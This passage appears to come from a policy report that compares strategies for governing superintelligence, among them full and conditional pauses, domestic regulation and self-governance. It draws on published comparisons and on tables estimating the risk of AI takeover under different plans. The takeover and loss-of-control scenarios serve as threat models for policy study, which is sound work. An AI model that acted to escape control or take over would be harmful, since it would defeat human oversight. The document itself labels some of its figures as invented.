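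A full pause of a year or two looks easier to administer than its low overall rating suggests. The United States and China could count chips and put inspectors in the main companies without new technology, and a secret project would have little time to overtake them. A pause of several decades has low administrative feasibility because governments would need sensors that don't yet work at scale, limits on chips, and a way to control research that may need less equipment each year. Both pauses rate low overall because neither government has agreed to stop or to accept such inspections.

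Verification makes a conditional pause harder to carry out internationally than domestically. Each country would have to test the other's private models to learn whether the trigger had been met, and confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. MIRI thinks existing chips may not be secure enough for this if a state tries to cheat. Waiting for the trigger also allows more time for chips to spread and AI methods to improve.

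A conditional pause between the two countries therefore rates medium for feasibility only if inspections start when they sign the agreement. If inspections wait until a model meets the trigger, the rating falls to low. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. So far, the talks have produced steps towards a hotline, which would not let either country count the other's chips.

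## How published comparisons rank the options

Several researchers have compared whole strategies for dealing with superintelligence, but they divide up the options differently than this report does. Their verdicts differ largely because they disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control and how soon it could arrive.

### The strategies they compare

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Both later helped draft the MIRI agreement.

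- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop AI development, then probably use them for a long worldwide halt.
- In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere.
- In Light-Touch, governments leave most decisions to the companies.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to hack or destroy any project that gets too far.

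Another analysis compares three strategies. Cooperative Development relies on regulation, shared standards and defensive technology to keep careful developers ahead. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States and its allies more or less nationalise their AI companies and try to win the race. A Global Moratorium slows or stops frontier development worldwide, immediately or when a trigger is met.

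Parikh describes five options in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*. Under dominance, one country leads and polices the rest. Relinquishment is a temporary moratorium. Immunization makes society more resistant to AI-enabled attacks. Standardization puts international inspectors in charge of common rules. Under coproduction, several countries build advanced AI in a joint project.

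Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, compares restraint by a single developer, by one country and by many. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

The next table shows the closest match for each of the five options.

| Option | Barnett and Scher | Three-strategy analysis | Carlsmith | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | Light-Touch | Cooperative Development | Restraint by one developer | None |
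| Domestic regulation | Light-Touch, if mild | Cooperative Development | Domestic regulation | None |
| Transparency coordination | Part of the off switch | Cooperative Development | Part of international restraint | Standardization |
| Conditional pause | Off switch, used after a warning | Global Moratorium with a trigger | Approval before each new stage | Relinquishment |
| Full pause | Halt | Global Moratorium | A stop with no approvals | Relinquishment, if it starts at once |
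| No match among the five | US National Project, Threat of Sabotage | Strategic Advantage | Restraint that a dominant power imposes | Dominance, immunization, coproduction |

The matches are loose. Light-Touch and Cooperative Development each cover several of the five options, so a verdict on either cannot establish whether self-governance is better than regulation. A strict legal limit on research compute doesn't clearly fit anywhere in Barnett and Scher's scheme, since it is too strong for Light-Touch and too narrow for a worldwide halt. The strategies in the last row are mostly ways to win the race or survive its results, though one of them, sabotage, does restrain development without anyone agreeing to it.

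### What each comparison favours

Barnett and Scher rate each strategy on four risks. One is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, as it would under a permanent global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
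| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No other strategy beats the halt on any of the four risks, so even a reader who doubts that AI will escape control, and ignores the first column, would prefer the halt on these ratings. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and none measures feasibility. Barnett and Scher separately describe the halt as difficult to implement and Light-Touch as easy, because Light-Touch is what happens by default. In 2026 MIRI repeated their conclusion that a global halt is the only sufficient response. If governments won't accept a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build the off switch first.

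In the three-strategy analysis, the best choice depends on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions and how soon AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely. Alignment counts as easy if current methods are enough and hard if it needs fundamentally new ones.

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
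| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stricter oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

The two forecasts of white-collar automation mentioned earlier, June 2027 and February 2029, both fall in the first column. If either is about right, Cooperative Development is not the best choice at any level of alignment difficulty, even though most current policy resembles it. Someone who expects such AI in 2040 would use the middle column and could still favour Cooperative Development unless alignment is hard.

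This table also leaves out most of the feasibility problem. It is based on the assumption that all three strategies are possible and, apart from timing and difficulty, equally attractive. According to the same analysis, a moratorium is the hardest of the three to get adopted.

Carlsmith gives more weight to practical obstacles. Because governments already regulate dangerous industries and can enforce their rules, he is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. Internationally, he thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophically dangerous AI for a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

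His main reason is that research is harder to police than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause because fewer people would be working on capabilities, but automated research could speed it up.

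Carlsmith also sees a problem with restarting development after a pause. Under domestic law, a regulator can study a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, and so judge whether its next model is safe. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. A pause with no process for approving new models avoids this problem, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept such a pause.

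Parikh lists the conditions under which each plan could work rather than choosing a winner. That is a sensible way to handle the disagreement, since researchers could investigate whether several of those conditions hold.

### The assumptions that change the ranking

The best choice among these options probably depends most on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a domestic slowdown could provide most of the time needed. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, in which case the world would need a pause that can outlast several changes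 of government.

The size of the American lead affects several options. Parikh's dominance plan needs a large lead, AI that is easy to control, or progress so fast that a small lead soon becomes a large one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months, which is not a large lead, and this weakens the case for trying to win and for a long domestic slowdown. Standardization, by contrast, requires that no uncooperative country be far ahead. But close rivals also have less time to respond to cheating, as Gan calculated, so a small lead makes an agreement more necessary but no easier to keep.

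A pause is also worth more if people use it well. Carlsmith asks how much safer each year of delay must make the world to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people alive today only if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. For the survival of civilisation, Carlsmith assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year from other threats, such as nuclear war, so a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. In the earlier example, a ten-year pause that halved a 10% risk would lower it by an average of half a point a year, which is too little to benefit people alive today but enough to improve civilisation's chance of survival.

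Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to pass both tests easily, but later years might not. Much depends on who does the safety research. He wants AI to do a large part of it, so a pause would have to leave researchers enough compute and capable enough models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make people more intelligent and have them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

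The rankings also depend on what happens if an attempt fails. The three-strategy analysis warns that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it would slow the most careful developers most and use up the lead that other strategies need. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that racing may end in the same catastrophe. That reply is good if alignment is very hard, but if careful developers could have succeeded with their lead intact, a failed moratorium would take away a real chance of avoiding catastrophe.

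### Multiplying the chances

Published estimates exist for the kind of calculation used earlier to compare a full pause with a licensing law. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from Plan A, where safety has the most support, to Plan E, where almost nobody works on it. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. Charbel Raphael lists the estimated probability of each situation and the risk of AI takeover in each.

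| Plan | Chance of this situation | Risk of takeover in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

On these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.38 points. Moving one point from D to C lowers it by 0.25, and from E to D by 0.30. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore more useful than working towards Plan C if the same effort shifts at least two-thirds as much probability. Greenblatt concludes that most work should go into Plans C and D, which makes sense if Plan A is much harder to bring about.

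The calculation for each option needs three factors: the chance that it is adopted, the chance that it lasts long enough to matter, and the share of the danger it removes if it does. All figures below are invented.

| Assumptions | Option | Adoption | Holds | Danger removed if it holds | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies behave well | Self-governance | 90% | 50% | 10% | 4.5% |
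| Companies behave well | Full pause | 3% | 40% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Companies give way under pressure | Self-governance | 90% | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Companies give way under pressure | Full pause | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4.0% |

The order reverses even though the pause is equally effective in both sets. To match self-governance, the pause would need about a 14% chance of adoption with the first set's other figures, but less than 1% with the second set's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a worldwide pause, so two careful people could easily rank the two options differently.

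The formula assigns no harm to a failed pause, but a failure could leave the world worse off. In the first set, the pause fails 60% of the time after adoption. If each failure adds 20% to the danger, the pause's expected benefit drops from about 1.0% to 0.6%. The benefit reaches zero if each failure adds about 53% to the danger. In the second set, where the pause is more likely to hold, each failure would have to add 80% to cancel the benefit.

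### How the options affect each other

The multiplication also treats the options as mutually exclusive, even though governments and companies can pursue several at once. Parikh gives the example of a temporary moratorium that lasts until international standards are ready. Several countries could also build AI together as part of a dominant coalition. In either case, the value of one step depends on what follows it.

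Work on one option can help another. Suppose that, in the first set of figures, embedded evaluators taught governments how to inspect AI companies, and this raised the chance of a pause from 3% to 5% and the chance that it would hold from 40% to 60%. The pause's expected benefit would rise from about 1.0% to 2.4%, and the extra 1.4 points should then count toward self-governance, in addition to its own 4.5.

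Self-governance can also do harm. In the second set, it is worth less than 0.4%, while each percentage point added to the chance of a pause is worth 0.4%. If the companies' promises persuaded legislators that a treaty was unnecessary, and so lowered the chance of a pause from 10% to 9%, self-governance would do slightly more harm than good. An advocate of a full pause who opposes voluntary measures may therefore be reasoning correctly from pessimistic assumptions, but should still support any measure that makes a later pause easier to verify.

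According to the three-strategy analysis, a government can move from Cooperative Development to either of the other strategies fairly easily, but Strategic Advantage is hard to abandon once rivals have started racing in response. This is a good reason to begin with milder measures, though a weaker one if superintelligence could arrive before governments make the switch.

### Which step should come first

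Amodei would start with domestic limits on the speed of development, but would not stop it without an international agreement. In September he listed three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on that order, but in November he made American legislation the next step. He rejected a pause that month, but on 7 December *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei still warned against the United States delaying alone.

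A government can order its own companies to slow down without a rival's agreement, which is the case for acting at home first. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, extends this argument to a moratorium. It says an American ban on training runs beyond the size of the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no sign of international enforcement. Such a ban might have had smaller downsides when AI was contributing little to its own development. China could now use the pause to catch up.

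Starting with an agreement avoids that danger, but both sides have to want the same deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place. A freeze at current levels would do that. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The threat might work if China believed the United States could carry it out, but it might also convince China that the United States wanted to win and was using safety as an excuse.

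Lifland favours an early American pause, which he would use to open talks with China on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down. MIRI accepts that a domestic pause could serve as leverage if the United States was confident that other countries' AI posed no threat yet, but thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to win support for.

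Lifland's plan would make the American offer more believable, because stopping would mean giving up part of the American lead. In the round-number version of Gan's example, about two-fifths of the lead is lost in the first three months of a 12-month catch-up, so a government that wanted to try this should prepare its terms and inspection plans before it paused.

Governments could also prepare before deciding whether to slow down. MIRI's off switch is one example, since people can agree that governments should be able to stop AI development without agreeing that they should do it now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise want governments to build up their ability to regulate, but to avoid overregulation in the short term. MIRI adds that the risk of a global dictatorship is relatively low if countries build the off switch together, but that if they stop only after one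 country has won a decisive advantage, that country may keep control.

Preparing first is the easiest option to agree on, but the necessary systems could take years to build. If AI can fully automate its own research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, those systems would be ready too late unless governments slowed their AI companies in the meantime.
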